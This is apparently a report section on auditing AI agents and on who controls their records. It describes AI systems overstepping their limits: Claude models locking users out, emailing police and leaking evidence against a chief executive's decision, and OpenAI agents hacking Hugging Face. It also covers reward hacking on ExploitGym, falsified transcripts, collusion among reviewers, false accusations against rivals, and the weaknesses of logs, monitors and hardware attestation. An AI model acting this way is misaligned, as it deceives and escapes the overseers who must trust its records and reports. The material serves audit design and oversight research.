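A reviewer can also become more lenient without anyone arguing with it. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, had three models check solutions to mathematics problems. Some checks came straight after the model had audited and repaired a solution to a different problem, and others after an unrelated exchange of similar length. The audit and repair lowered the rate of false alarms in all 15 combinations of model and wording, by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points. The models had become more reluctant to report an error, with no detectable improvement in telling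 correct solutions from incorrect ones.

A reviewer that becomes more reluctant to flag work, but no better at telling faulty work from sound work, will miss more faults. Suppose it starts by flagging 80 per cent of faulty work and 20 per cent of sound work. If it then flags only 15 per cent of sound work, the standard model of signal detection implies that it will flag only about 74 per cent of faulty work. Mazaheri and Mazaheri still consider the change an improvement in their test, because 82 per cent of the false alarms they checked by hand were plainly wrong. An auditor looking for rare and serious faults might prefer the extra false alarms. Starting each review in a fresh context would avoid the increase in reluctance.

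### Reporting to people without being asked

Models sometimes act against wrongdoers. In 2025, VentureBeat's *Anthropic faces backlash to Claude 4 Opus behavior* quoted Anthropic's description of tests in which Claude Opus 4 discovered serious wrongdoing. When the model had command-line access and an instruction such as "take initiative", it sometimes locked users out of systems or emailed the press and the police.

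In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson tested whether models report problems without such an instruction. They asked models to make an email to investors as compelling as possible. The company's files included a legal review showing that its main client, a government agency in Myanmar, used its product to surveil an ethnic minority. Kimi K2.5 disclosed the problem in 65 per cent of runs, and DeepSeek v3.2 never did. When the researchers replaced the review with harmless text, Kimi's rate fell to zero, so it was reacting to the content and not just to the presence of a legal file.

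Kimi disclosed the problem in 88 per cent of emails to the company's board, but in 29 per cent of those to a reporter, 23 per cent of those to a regulator and 11 per cent of those to landlords. A model's r can therefore vary widely with the recipient, and a high rate of reporting to managers may be weak evidence of what the same model would tell an outsider.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026) describes an Anthropic simulation in which Claude Opus 4.5 discovered conflicting safety results for a new model. Claude raised them with colleagues and then with a fictional version of the company's chief executive, who decided to go ahead. Claude accepted the decision in its reply, but then tried to alert outside researchers and helped a junior employee leak the evidence. Its instructions included "do the right thing, even when it's hard". Maury Shenk, who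 runs another AI alignment company, objected that researchers can build such scenarios to produce a particular outcome.

Anthropic called Claude's conduct clearly misaligned and said it needed mitigation. If developers train this behaviour away, such models will disclose less to the public, so outsiders can't rely on leaks instead of an audit. An approved channel to an outside auditor would let an agent report a fault without disobeying anyone.

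What models say they would do is also a poor guide to what they actually do. In *Mind the Gap*, models answering moral dilemmas as themselves chose to report wrongdoing more often than they predicted people would. But the peer-preservation trials show that models may act quite differently when they have a task and are working with another model.

### False accusations

In an ecosystem of AI agents, one agent may be the only witness to what another operator's agent did. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) therefore proposes that agents file incident reports about one another, with filters to block large volumes of worthless reports.

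Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated such reporting among agents that competed to market products, run chatbots or catch fish from a shared lake. Half the agents ran on a model that the researchers had trained on harmful material unrelated to these tasks, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. The system removed an agent as soon as another agent reported it. In the marketing and chatbot settings, the badly trained agents filed many false reports against competitors, and the system removed well-behaved agents nearly as fast as badly behaved ones. Only the badly trained agents mentioned in their written reasoning that reporting could eliminate rivals.

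In the fishing setting, the same kind of agents made mostly accurate reports. When one agent overfished, the rest had fewer fish to catch, so accurate reports served the agents' own goals. Whether an accusation is credible depends partly on what the accuser gains from it, as it did when the NASD's dealers pursued small trading firms.

### Why agreement among agents proves little

When nobody knows the right answer, an operator may be tempted to judge reviewers by whether they agree. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser developed a careful version of this idea, called peer prediction. It treats each report as a forecast of what another reviewer will report, and pays for the forecast's accuracy (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016, *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*).

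Suppose honest reviewers find a fault in 20 per cent of cases. A reviewer who has found a fault puts the probability that a second reviewer will find one at 60 per cent, while a reviewer who has found nothing puts it at 10 per cent. Under the Brier rule, a common way to score forecasts, the payments (multiplied by 100) are as follows.

| Reviewer's own report | Other reviewer reports a fault | Other reviewer reports "clean" |
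|---|---|---|
| Fault | 68 | 28 |
| Clean | −62 | 98 |

If the other reviewer is honest, a reviewer who has found a fault earns 52 on average by reporting it and 2 by hiding it. One who has found nothing earns 82 by reporting "clean" and 32 by inventing a fault. Honesty earns more in both situations, and honest reviewers earn 76 on average. But if all reviewers report "clean" without looking, each earns 98 every time, and one who reports a real fault while the others report "clean" earns 28.

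Agents that always report "clean" would agree perfectly without discussing it first, but their agreement would carry no information. Where faults are rare, training that rewards agreement could push every reviewer towards always reporting "clean".

People don't always respond to these payments as the theory predicts. In an online experiment that Kong and colleagues describe, participants told the truth more often for a flat fee than under peer prediction. But the task took little effort, and nobody had told them that honesty could be an equilibrium. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) mentions another study in which empty reports did not appear to be a problem.

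Kong and colleagues show how to adjust the payments so that honesty earns more than any other equilibrium when there are only two possible reports. The designer must know in advance how often reviewers find faults and how closely their findings are related. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proves that without this knowledge, in a large class of schemes, honesty can never pay more than a conspiracy in which everyone swaps the labels "fault" and "clean". A few cases with known answers would expose the swap. No payment rule of this kind helps when all the reviewers make the same honest mistake.

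Agents can also coordinate in ways an auditor would not see in their messages. Ye and Steinhardt cite research in which pricing agents that competed for profit came to charge more than they would have in a competitive market. Agents might also pass signals inside work that looks ordinary. An auditor who finds no message proposing a deal therefore can't conclude that the reviewers reached their verdicts independently.

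### What would make the reports more trustworthy

An operator can measure reporting without relying on agreement by planting faults with known answers, as in Rahman's scheme. The peer-preservation trials tested reporting this way, since the researchers knew the correct grades. An operator could also plant the same fault twice, once with serious consequences for the agent under review and once with none. Since the fault is equally visible both times, a drop in reporting would suggest that the reviewer was withholding reports.

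The operator also needs to count false alarms. In *Computation, not weight access* (2026), researchers planted patterns in networks that make clinical predictions and had language models audit them. The auditing model described the planted patterns faithfully, but it reported noise and accidents of training just as faithfully. A score based only on the planted patterns would not have included those extra reports. These research tests don't show how well planted faults would work in a company's daily reviews.

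Checks should also include cases in which the agents reported nothing. If an operator investigates only what agents mention, an agent can avoid a check by leaving something out. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) studied this problem with models that had to explain which factors influenced their answers. In theory, choosing a small share of checks regardless of the explanation removes the reward for omissions without increasing the total number of checks. Results from five models were consistent with this. The models did not reliably work out the incentive themselves, but they followed it when the prompt explained it, so operators should tell agents how checks are chosen.

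Giving the reviewer separate instructions is easy to try, and limited evidence suggests it helps. The reminder in Strange Loop Canon's test cut wrongly dropped objections by two thirds. The separation also has to cover what the reviewer has already read and done, since Mazaheri and Mazaheri's models became more lenient even though the instructions for the current task were identical in every condition.

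Separate rewards have had less testing. OpenAI's confession training scored a model's admission separately from its answer, but the model reported only on itself. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes dedicated whistleblower agents that don't compete with the agents they watch, and a bounty for reports that an overseer has verified. Ye and Steinhardt tested a related idea in their simulations, giving each agent a reliability score and increasing the penalties for repeated false reports. Their best version removed bad agents as successfully as the simple rule did, while removing half as many good ones. Both methods work only if someone can establish whether a report is true, which requires records that neither the accuser nor the accused can alter.

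## Who controls the records

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company, and some of them falsified the records of what they had done. Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, investigated the incident with Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR. Their report of 26 August is the most complete outside examination of an agent collective so far. It shows how much an audit depends on e, the chance that a fault leaves a usable record, and on who selects, keeps and can change the records.

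### The attack on Hugging Face

ExploitGym is a test of hacking skill. Each agent receives a program with a known weakness and must use it to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be hacked in the intended way, a flaw they did not plan. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. Those with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and on 8 July some began leaving messages in a software store from which all the agents could install packages.

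By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they inferred from the paper describing ExploitGym that the scorer would also check their transcripts (records of their reasoning and actions) to see how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the flags alone would have earned full marks. The agents, expecting one, tried to make their cheating look legitimate and to find out how the scorer worked. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, mostly to look for clues about the scorer. They reached private databases and code before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

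The agents had a reason to falsify their transcripts because they expected someone to audit them. Other operators could create the same incentive if they train agents to pass a review and the agents can access the records the reviewer will read.

No agent is known to have told a person what was going on. A scan of the transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so, and none in which it tried. The investigators therefore had to reconstruct events from the records.

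### The terms of the investigation

On 29 July OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. They covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together and, at OpenAI's request, whether ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion had gone, whether OpenAI's own inquiry and repairs were adequate, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, and how training had produced the behaviour.

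OpenAI also set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July. At the Black Hat security conference, the company said that its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and that they continued to compromise OpenAI's systems after 13 July. The investigators could not examine in any depth what happened before or after the review period, so readers have only OpenAI's account of it.

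The investigators took no fee. METR states that it has never accepted funding from AI companies, although it uses significant amounts of free access to their models. OpenAI supplied credits worth roughly $400,000 for this investigation. The investigators used them for the work, so the credits were not income like an audit fee. But the investigation could not have covered nearly as much material without them, and OpenAI decided how many to give.

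The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI had planned for two, then invited them back twice. They spoke to nine researchers in some depth. They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also couldn't question the unreleased model behind about 95 per cent of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated it and blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. This meant the investigators couldn't rerun the agents under slightly different conditions.

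OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, except for a general description of the scope and terms. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and in response the investigators corrected errors and changed the structure, emphasis and tone.

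### How the selection of records changed the findings

OpenAI first provided about 80 transcripts and later about 200 more, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On their second visit, the investigators tested how complete this set was by drawing 100 random messages from the board and looking for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the author of only three. OpenAI ran a larger check and estimated the coverage at roughly 30 per cent.

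For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler rule and supplied 1,196 transcripts, covering every ExploitGym agent that ran on either of the two models and whose transcript mentioned the main board during the week of the attack. The investigators repeated their test with another 100 messages and traced 99 of them to an agent in the enlarged set, though some matches were less certain than others. If 5 per cent of messages had come from agents outside the set, there would be only about a 4 per cent chance of tracing 99 or more out of 100.

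The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified entries in their transcripts. They had missed it in their earlier search for deception. A report based on the two days OpenAI first planned would have left this out, even if OpenAI had chosen the first transcripts in good faith.

At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or 7 per cent, contained falsified entries, in which the recorded action or result was not the real one. All the examples the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognise. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the automated search missed a few known cases. At least 20 per cent of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts.

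Many agents also wanted to change existing entries. Some edited log files they could reach, but this did not affect the transcripts, which OpenAI had recorded separately. The investigators found no successful tampering up to 13 July but could not rule it out, partly because thorough tampering might leave no trace. They argue that agents would probably have gone through intermediate stages between crude tests and invisible forgery, and that some of those stages would have been detected. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on a search that had already missed some of the crude tests.

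Other records disappeared without any intent to deceive. On 6 July, while responding to an outage that the agents had caused, OpenAI replaced the software store with a fresh copy, which erased all earlier messages. The investigators saw only one transcript from before that date, and had only OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps from the ten days in between. Technical resets removed the records of another 3 to 4 per cent of what the agents did after they found the board. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock.

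They believe they had records of a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board from 7 to 13 July. That is very good coverage of one week, but it doesn't support any conclusion about the weeks before and after.

### An analyst that had taken part

The investigators could not read all this themselves. Most transcripts were extremely long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Even if each were only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 8,000 working days to read them all. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that accounted for about 5 per cent of the activity under investigation.

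These agents searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or attacking Hugging Face, and wrote well over a thousand pages. One agent overlooked a large amount of data for a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators expect that other errors remain.

They also found that Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The analysing agent did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analysing agent thought the first might have exaggerated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

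The investigators did not notice Sol lying, but they doubt that they would have detected it. Even without any such bias, the research on shared errors suggests that a model may miss the same things as its copies. A model from a different developer would have been a useful check, at least on a sample. OpenAI might not have wanted to send its agents' raw reasoning to a competitor, but it could have avoided that by running an openly available model on its own computers.

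Some findings depend less on Sol's judgement than others, because anyone with the data can count messages or search for the name of the message board. Claims about motives depend on it much more, as does the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people. If Sol's reports don't mention a behaviour, that is only weak evidence that it didn't happen, because Sol was inclined to excuse the behaviour it was looking for.

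### Was it independent?

Some critics said this investigation should not be called independent. They objected to the narrow range of dates and questions, the small team, the use of Sol, and above all OpenAI's control over redactions and over who would be invited next time. One wanted a neutral body with powers like those of air accident investigators. Another argued that the team should have withdrawn publicly once it became clear that the agents had started coordinating before the period the investigators could examine.

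METR had reasons to accept OpenAI's terms. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had already called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's findings. It wanted these investigations to explain the agents' motives and how training and deployment had produced them. OpenAI's terms covered the motives but not the training. No law required OpenAI to accept any outsider, so without METR it would probably have reported on the incident alone. In a summary of the report, Greenblatt calls the exercise an excellent precedent.

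The investigators also disclose that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that they did not want to discourage companies from calling in outsiders after future incidents. They write that "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

This is the same pressure that future fees put on an accounting firm, except that METR stands to lose access instead of income. Under the SEC's test, a reasonable investor who knew these facts might well conclude that the investigators lacked independence in appearance, whatever their state of mind. The report still contains many findings that embarrass OpenAI, so the pressure can't have suppressed everything. It more likely affected emphasis and wording, and readers can't tell where. They could judge this more easily if METR had published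 the draft it wrote before OpenAI's comments, with only the confidential passages removed.

Better terms would not have solved all the problems, because even a government inspector with full legal powers would have found the early messages gone and faced the same falsified entries.

### Four kinds of record

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence by who could have altered it without anyone noticing. The weakest kind is the agent's own account, such as a purchasing agent's monthly statement that it has not paid any invoice twice. Logs that the operator keeps are stronger, followed by logs whose fingerprints an outside witness holds. Records signed by protected hardware are the strongest. The table shows whether an outsider should be able to detect three sorts of tampering with each kind of evidence.

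| Kind of record | Agent alters it | Operator alters it later | Operator invents it from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own account | No | No | No |
| Log kept by the operator | Yes | No | No |
| Log with an outside witness | Yes | Yes | No |
| Record signed by attested hardware | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An audit's conclusion is only as reliable as the least reliable record it depends on. If a signed record proves that an invoice was a duplicate, but only an ordinary log proves that the agent paid it, an operator can hide the payment by changing the log.

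### Logs that the operator keeps

An operator's log protects against the agent only if the agent can't influence what goes into it, and the falsified transcripts show that operators can't take this for granted. The log files that OpenAI's agents edited were worthless as evidence, while the separately recorded transcripts were much more reliable. Operators should therefore record actions on a system for which the agents have no passwords, and as close as possible to where each action takes effect.

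In October 2026 METR argued that developers should treat the tools for observing agents as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems had started to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. Separately, an employee from METR and another from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

Even if no agent can alter a log, the operator can still delete or rewrite any line, so the log gives an outsider little protection against the operator. There is no sign that OpenAI deleted or rewrote anything. It attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed nothing that contradicted this, but they could not prove it from the transcripts alone.

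Most operators can keep such logs today, and rules increasingly require them. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, and British guidance of September 2026 for public bodies includes logging and preserving records. Neither requires a log in which outsiders can detect changes.

### Fingerprints lodged with a witness

A tamper-evident log addresses this weakness with a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters called a fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, changing a single letter gives a completely different one, and nobody has a practical way to construct another file with the same fingerprint.

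The operator computes a fingerprint for every entry in the log. It then joins the fingerprints in pairs, computes a fingerprint for each pair, and repeats this until only one is left. This last fingerprint, called the root, depends on every entry. The operator sends the root to an outside witness, who stores it with the date.

If an auditor later asks for an entry, the operator hands it over with the few other fingerprints needed to recalculate the root, at most 17 in a log of 70,000 entries. The auditor then checks that the result matches the root the witness holds. A similar calculation shows whether today's log contains everything in last week's, unchanged and in the same order. Because everyone checks against the same root, the operator also can't show one version of the log to a regulator and another to a customer.

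The witness never sees the entries, and the entries' fingerprints normally reveal nothing about their contents. A company can therefore use an outside witness without exposing trade secrets, so the confidentiality that led OpenAI to redact parts of the report would not be a reason to refuse one. The witness must be independent of the operator, because the scheme fails if the witness agrees to replace an old root. Using several witnesses reduces this risk.

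OpenAI copied the message board for the investigators on 20 July. OpenAI says agents had already gained administrator rights over the system that held it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had changed the board but couldn't rule it out. If OpenAI had sent a witness the root of the board's contents every hour, the investigators could have determined whether anything posted more than an hour before the agents gained those rights had been changed. A root sent before the deletion on 6 July would also have proved that something was missing afterward, but it couldn't have restored the messages.

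A witness would not have exposed the falsified transcript entries, because they were false before they reached the log, and false entries get valid fingerprints just as true ones do. An operator that invents a reassuring log before sending the root will also pass every later check. Sending roots often leaves the operator less time to invent one, but it can't prevent the operator from writing false entries as events happen.

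Public logs of the certificates that identify websites have used this method for more than a decade. An AI operator could adopt it without new research or special hardware. The operator mainly needs a reason, such as a demand from a regulator, an insurer or a large customer.

### Records signed by protected hardware

To detect records that are false from the start, an outsider needs to know what produced them. A digital signature provides part of this information by showing that whoever holds a certain secret key approved a message. OpenAI's agents adopted signatures themselves on 13 July, after one of them accidentally posted under another's name. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages that day. But the keys were linked only to names that the agents had picked, and at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

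Hardware attestation links the key to a particular program. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area with encrypted memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read or change what the program is doing. When the program starts, the processor computes its fingerprint and signs it with a secret key that nobody can extract from the chip. An outsider compares this fingerprint with that of the published program and checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key. If the fingerprints match and the signature is valid, records signed with the program's key come from that program and were not written by an employee.

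In Ghanem and Al-Bander's design, the whole purchasing agent would run in such an area. It would sign a record of every tool it uses, and the operator would add these records to a log with an outside witness. An auditor would check the hardware's statement and each important record's signature and place in the log, then repeat the invoice matching with different technology.

Attestation doesn't show that the program behaved well. An agent that pays an invoice twice inside protected hardware leaves an authentic record of both payments, but the record is useful only if someone notices the duplicate. Attestation may not even show that every part of the program was working. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a safety filter that was installed with most of its rules silently missing, which an attestation of the installed software would not have revealed.

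The sealed area also has to cover the part of the system where the agents' commands take effect. If a protected program records what an unprotected machine reports, someone who controls that machine can send the program false reports, and the hardware will sign them. Attestation could have prevented the falsified entries in July only if it had covered that part of the system.

Finally, everyone has to trust the chip and its manufacturer. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack protected areas, and none of the four kinds of record reveals a successful attack on the hardware's own key.

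### Benchmark audits in protected hardware

A simpler use of the same hardware is to prove that a particular model got a particular score. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype for a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other. The developer wants to keep its model secret, and the auditor wants to keep the test questions secret because the developer could train on them.

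The developer sends the model and the auditor sends the test, both encrypted, to a sealed area of the hardware, which runs the test. The hardware then signs a statement containing the score and the fingerprints of the model and the test, and a public log stores it. A customer can later use the model through another sealed area, which starts only if the model's fingerprint matches the audited one. This prevents a developer from submitting a well-behaved model for testing and selling a different one.

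Schnabl and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the sealed area and $2.61 on the same number of ordinary processor cores. It cost $0.12 on a graphics processor, the kind of chip that normally runs such models. The protection thus roughly doubled the cost, and most of the rest came from the lack of a graphics processor. The prototype was also about 100 times slower.

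The model had to be compressed to fit into the available memory, which lowered its accuracy on a test of general knowledge from 58.9 to 51.4 per cent. The system lets a developer have the compressed version tested and offer customers the full model, with proof that the compressed version derives from the full one. But the tested model then differs slightly from the one customers use.

They expect that graphics processors with built-in protection could reduce the overhead to about five times. When they wrote, this protection didn't extend across several processors working together, which the largest models need. In a purely mathematical alternative, the computation produces a proof of its own correctness, but Ghanem and Al-Bander judged in 2026 that this method wasn't yet ready for the largest models in commercial use. So developers can already buy the components, but proof of this kind for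 a leading model working as an agent exists only as a design.

An attested score is also no better than the test. If a model behaves well only because it recognises the test, the hardware will certify that result too. And a score from 500 prompts is weak evidence of what 1,200 copies of the model will do when they discover one another.

### Unaltered records can still be incomplete

None of these methods shows that the records cover everything an auditor needs. A fully authentic log can still leave out an agent, a day or a channel of communication. OpenAI's agents also exchanged messages through other parts of the software store and through outside services, which a fingerprint of the main board could not have revealed. The investigators learned of these messages because agents mentioned them in their transcripts, and they think the messages were a small minority of the traffic.

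Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to include a statement of its scope, covering whether the recording ran to the end, what group of events or agents the record comes from, and what was left out and why. They would let a record without this statement support conclusions only about what it directly shows. For the July transcripts, the statement would disclose that many have gaps, that they come from ExploitGym agents running on two models, and that they include only agents that mentioned one message board in one week, leaving out all other agents and dates. A reader would then know not to use them as evidence about OpenAI's agents in general.

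Such a statement can be wrong, so an auditor needs a way to test it. Numbering the entries reveals any that someone has removed, but not events that nobody recorded. To find those, the auditor needs a second record from a different source. The investigators used the message board as their second record, tracing random messages back to the transcripts. Without that comparison, they could not have known that the first set of transcripts held only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

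Both of those records came from OpenAI. A record that belongs to someone else is a stronger check, because the operator can't edit it. Hugging Face had its own evidence of the attack and reported that it had cut the agents off on 13 July, a date that agreed with the transcripts. An auditor could also compare the purchasing agent's log with the bank's list of payments, which would show a duplicate payment even if the agent had never recorded it.

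Keeping more records has a drawback, because they may contain personal data and trade secrets. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest reserving the strongest protection for the records that an audit's conclusions will depend on, but it is hard to know in advance which records those will be. For example, the main evidence of how OpenAI's agents organised themselves came from the storage area of a tool for installing software, which nobody had set up to log the agents' communication with one another.

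## Who appoints outside evaluators of AI, and on what terms

Almost every outsider who examines a leading AI company does so at the company's invitation. Most laws that would require such a company to hire an auditor have not yet taken effect, so the company and the evaluator negotiate who pays, what the evaluator may see and publish, and what happens if the company dislikes the findings.

Until recently the terms heavily favoured the company. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offered to pay all its outside assessors, some of whom declined, and never made payment depend on the results. But assessors needed OpenAI's approval before they published anything. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI released, confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models, the assessor's own work and the terms of the contract.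 An assessor who found a fault in an unreleased model would therefore have needed permission to disclose the fault or the confidentiality terms.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR obtained better terms for a pilot in early 2026, which led to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published that May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote a public report, which did not require the companies' approval.

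The pilot examined whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR organised the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments in February and March, but could not have made them highly resistant to the companies' countermeasures. It expected such deployments to become substantially more resistant within months.

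METR says the pilot was not designed to hold companies robustly to account. Any participant could leave without public notice until it had approved the use of its information. If a fifth company had joined, disliked what METR was finding and left, the published report would look the same, an example of the uninformative silence Dye described.

METR also disclosed a redaction publicly only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and some supporting details were left out without a note. It admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected the design of the pilot and how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, which may just be ordinary care. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. The lack of comparisons matters more to customers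 and regulators, who may most want to know which company is safer.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists the weaknesses of such tests. A model can do damage inside the company long before release, and much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model doesn't cover. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. The behaviour that led to the attack on Hugging Face arose well before the final version, so a test of that version could not have caught it.

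An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside an AI company with nearly the same access as its staff. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that evaluators should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised them the same access as an employee.

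Anthropic first chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture, but said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better.

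In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work with "employee-like access", and that the non-profit SecureBio was also an evaluator. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the METR team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. Their access may still have gaps, since Anthropic could decline individual requests during METR's earlier investigation of AI-assisted research at the company.

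In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit research laboratory, and Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than Altman promised, and Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

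Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI keeps for internal use. They can also read selected tests of model behaviour and many transcripts. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

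| Arrangement | Money | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four companies | No fee | Most capable internal models, non-public information | No company approval, but companies could withhold facts or leave silently |
| METR at Anthropic | No fee | Described as employee-like | No veto over conclusions |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic pays | Meant to be comparable to an employee's | Reporting rules unsettled when the work was announced |
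| Transluce at OpenAI | No fee; OpenAI covers computing costs | A few models, selected tests and transcripts | Transluce controls the text, but OpenAI can request redactions and bar results on internal-only models |

The bar on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction in the Transluce agreement, because the public can try a released model but knows almost nothing about one that OpenAI keeps internal. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside the management will read them, but that committee is part of the organisation being examined.

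Apollo Research has six people working at OpenAI for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the deal. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes further terms, under which OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but may not do so simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

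The rule about employees protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also lets the company keep an employee's account of a fault out of the report if there is no other evidence. However, Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits Apollo's own conclusions. A refusal can therefore serve as evidence, which was not possible under the 2025 contracts.

### Five conditions, and how far practice meets them

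In September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, which is a network of organisations that evaluate AI. Its five conditions cover independence, variety of evaluators, openness, protection from reprisal, and access.

An evaluator counts as independent only if it keeps full editorial control and no frontier AI company owns or governs it, does other significant business with it, or makes its pay depend on the findings. Accenture appears not to qualify because it does other significant business with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint group to bring Claude to Accenture's clients, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude.

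The rule on pay is weaker than it looks, because an evaluator paid a flat fee may still hope to be hired again the next year, as Gujarat's auditors did.

The signatories also want each company to use several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements. Anthropic and OpenAI have both engaged more than one. But evaluators can check one another's findings only if at least two of them measure the same thing. OpenAI has given each of its four a different focus, so if one misses a fault, the others may not be examining that area. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

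The Forum accepts redactions that protect trade secrets, customers, privacy, security or public safety, provided the redaction process has a time limit. It also wants evaluators to be able to speak directly to the company's board, which Transluce can do by taking a dispute to the board committee. The Forum would not allow the ban on publishing results about internal-only models, because the ban excludes a whole class of findings whether or not they contain a secret.

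Protection from reprisal is the least developed of the five. The signatories want safeguards against retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues if an evaluator's conclusions are unflattering. METR has raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it doesn't need any AI company's money. But evaluators also need access, which donors can't provide. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details, so Transluce may still be negotiating access for it while writing its first report.

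The last condition is that evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged staff, with exceptions for customers' data, and that they can talk privately with employees. Anthropic has promised METR something close to this, while OpenAI has so far granted much less.

### The standard behind the letter

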